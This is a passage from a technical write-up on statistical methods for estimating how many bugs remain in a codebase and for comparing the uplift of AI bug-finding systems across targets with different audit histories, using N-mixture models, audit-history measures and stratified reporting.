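In a simulation where items had 10 defects on average and the inspectors found 40% and 70% of them, the standard deviation of the estimate was 2.5 with 100 items and 1.0 with 500.

The formula assumes that the number of defects per item follows a Poisson distribution, which is reasonable for identical products from one factory. Bug counts vary far more across software projects with different audit histories. If half the targets had 10 bugs and half had 30, the formula would give an average of 4 bugs per target instead of 20, because the differences between targets would inflate its estimate of the share of bugs the finders detect.

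### Why ecologists distrust these estimates

Link, Schofield and colleagues (2018), in *On the robustness of N‐mixture models*, found that small violations of the models' assumptions could cause large biases, and that tests of model fit were unlikely to reveal the problem. They examined double counting, changes in the population between visits, and changes in the chance of detection.

All three happen in bug finding, when evaluators fail to merge duplicates, developers change the code between runs, or some runs work better than others. For example, suppose a target has 20 bugs and a finder's recall is 40% in half its runs and 60% in the other half. The finder still finds 10 bugs per run on average, but the standard deviation rises from 2.2 to about 3. An evaluator who assumed constant recall would estimate that the target has 83 bugs.

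Differences in difficulty cause the opposite error. In the earlier example with 100 easy bugs and 100 hard ones, the original finder A's repeated counts imply a pool of about 112, the same underestimate as capture-recapture. The same counts can fit a few easy bugs, many hard bugs or a mixture, so the estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

PROBE allows a test on real data. The ten runs of GPT-5.6 Luna found between 168 and 209 of the reference bugs, with an average of 188. The variation between runs implies a pool of about 740 bugs, but the reference set has 2,457. The 95% confidence interval for the pool's size runs from about 290 to infinity, so the counts barely narrow it down.

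*Computational aspects of N-mixture models* (Dennis, Morgan and Ridout) shows that infinite estimates can arise when detection is unlikely and there are few visits. *On the reliability of N‐mixture models for count data* (Barker, Schofield and colleagues, 2018) recommends collecting additional data on detection if absolute numbers are needed. With bug finders, this data could come from planted bugs or records of which runs found the same bugs. For relative numbers, the paper recommends Poisson regression, which the finder-and-target model above uses.

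### What to record about a target's history

Evaluators can measure much of a target's audit history, although each measure has weaknesses:

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Years of fuzzing and the share of the code that fuzzers reach | Some code may never have run under a fuzzer |
| Paid audits | Dates, hours and the parts of the code covered | Developers may have rewritten the code since |
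| Earlier AI scans | Models, harnesses, budgets and bugs fixed | Searches that found nothing often leave no record |
| Past CVEs | The number per year and when each flaw entered the code | A high number can reflect many bugs or many searchers |
| Code age | The median age of a line | Old code may have had few readers |
| Churn | The share of lines changed each year | Some projects check every change with AI tools |

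Audit history can also vary within a project. A codebase might contain a file-reading component that has been fuzzed for ten years and a new feature that nobody has audited. Evaluators can treat these parts as separate targets, which also gives the regression more data.

These measures are useful for predicting how a finder will do on new code. When finders share a target, the regression can estimate the average uplift without them, because the target effect already includes everything about the target.

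An evaluator could also use them in place of the target effects, which would allow comparisons between finders that share no target. But this assumes that two targets with the same recorded history are equally productive to search, apart from chance. PROBE's unexplained differences suggest that their productivity could easily differ by a factor of two or more.

### Letting uplift depend on history

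Earlier searches change which bugs remain, so one finder's uplift over another can differ between neglected and hardened code. The regression can allow for this with an interaction, an extra term that lets the gap between finders grow or shrink as the amount of earlier auditing increases:

log(uplift of B over A) = baseline gap + γ × audit history

If γ is zero, B's uplift is the same everywhere. If it is positive, B's uplift is larger on heavily audited code.

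A and B's results can't show what γ is, because they share only one target. Suppose that B's uplift changes by the same factor from the neglected target to the middling one as from the middling one to the hardened one. All three of these cases fit the four yields exactly:

| Change at each step | Uplift, neglected | Uplift, middling | Uplift, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Stays the same | 2 | 2 | 2 |
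| Doubles | 1 | 2 | 4 |

To choose between them, the evaluator needs at least one more shared target with a different history. An evaluator who mainly cares about hardened code would naturally run A on the hardened target, although finding two or three bugs there would leave a lot of uncertainty.

How a target was audited matters too, because fuzzing and AI scans probably leave different bugs behind. A single score for how much a target has been audited would hide these differences.

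Other results suggest that the ranking of finders can depend on the target. In CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on C and C++, and Muse Wonder scored highest on Go. Across ten classes of weakness, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each led in three, Gemini 4 Argon led in two, Muse Wonder led in one, and the tenth was a tie. Some of these changes in ranking must be luck, because the four agents' overall scores were within three percentage points and each class had only 17 to 40 tasks. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern on other skills, with several Claude models scoring higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that involves images.

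### Reporting uplift by stratum

Evaluators can group the shared targets with similar histories into strata and report uplift for each stratum to show how it varies. They should define the strata before seeing the results, since otherwise they could choose boundaries that favour one finder.

Suppose an evaluator runs A and B on several targets in each of three strata. The last column shows how far the uplift could fall if B actually had up to 1.5 times A's computing budget and yield were proportional to budget:

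| Stratum | A's yield | B's yield | B's uplift | 95% confidence interval | Range for unequal budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No known audits | 160 | 192 | 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.5 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Years of fuzzing only | 48 | 84 | 1.75 | 1.2 to 2.5 | 1.2 to 1.75 |
| Fuzzing, paid audits and AI scans | 10 | 25 | 2.5 | 1.2 to 5.2 | 1.7 to 2.5 |
| All targets | 218 | 301 | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 0.9 to 1.4 |

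The overall figure of 1.4 has the narrowest confidence interval, but it mostly reflects the unaudited code, where the finders reported about 70% of their bugs. A maintainer of a heavily audited project would learn more from the less precise figure of 2.5.

The confidence interval accounts only for chance, and the last column for only one doubtful assumption. If both errors favored B on the most heavily audited code, its true uplift there could be as low as 0.8. The evaluator can repeat the calculation for other doubtful choices, such as whether to merge similar bugs, whose severity ratings to use, or which stratum a target belongs in.

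If a stratum has no shared targets, the evaluator should leave its uplift blank or label any figure as a prediction. For A and B's original four searches, the only measured uplift is the 2 on the middling target.
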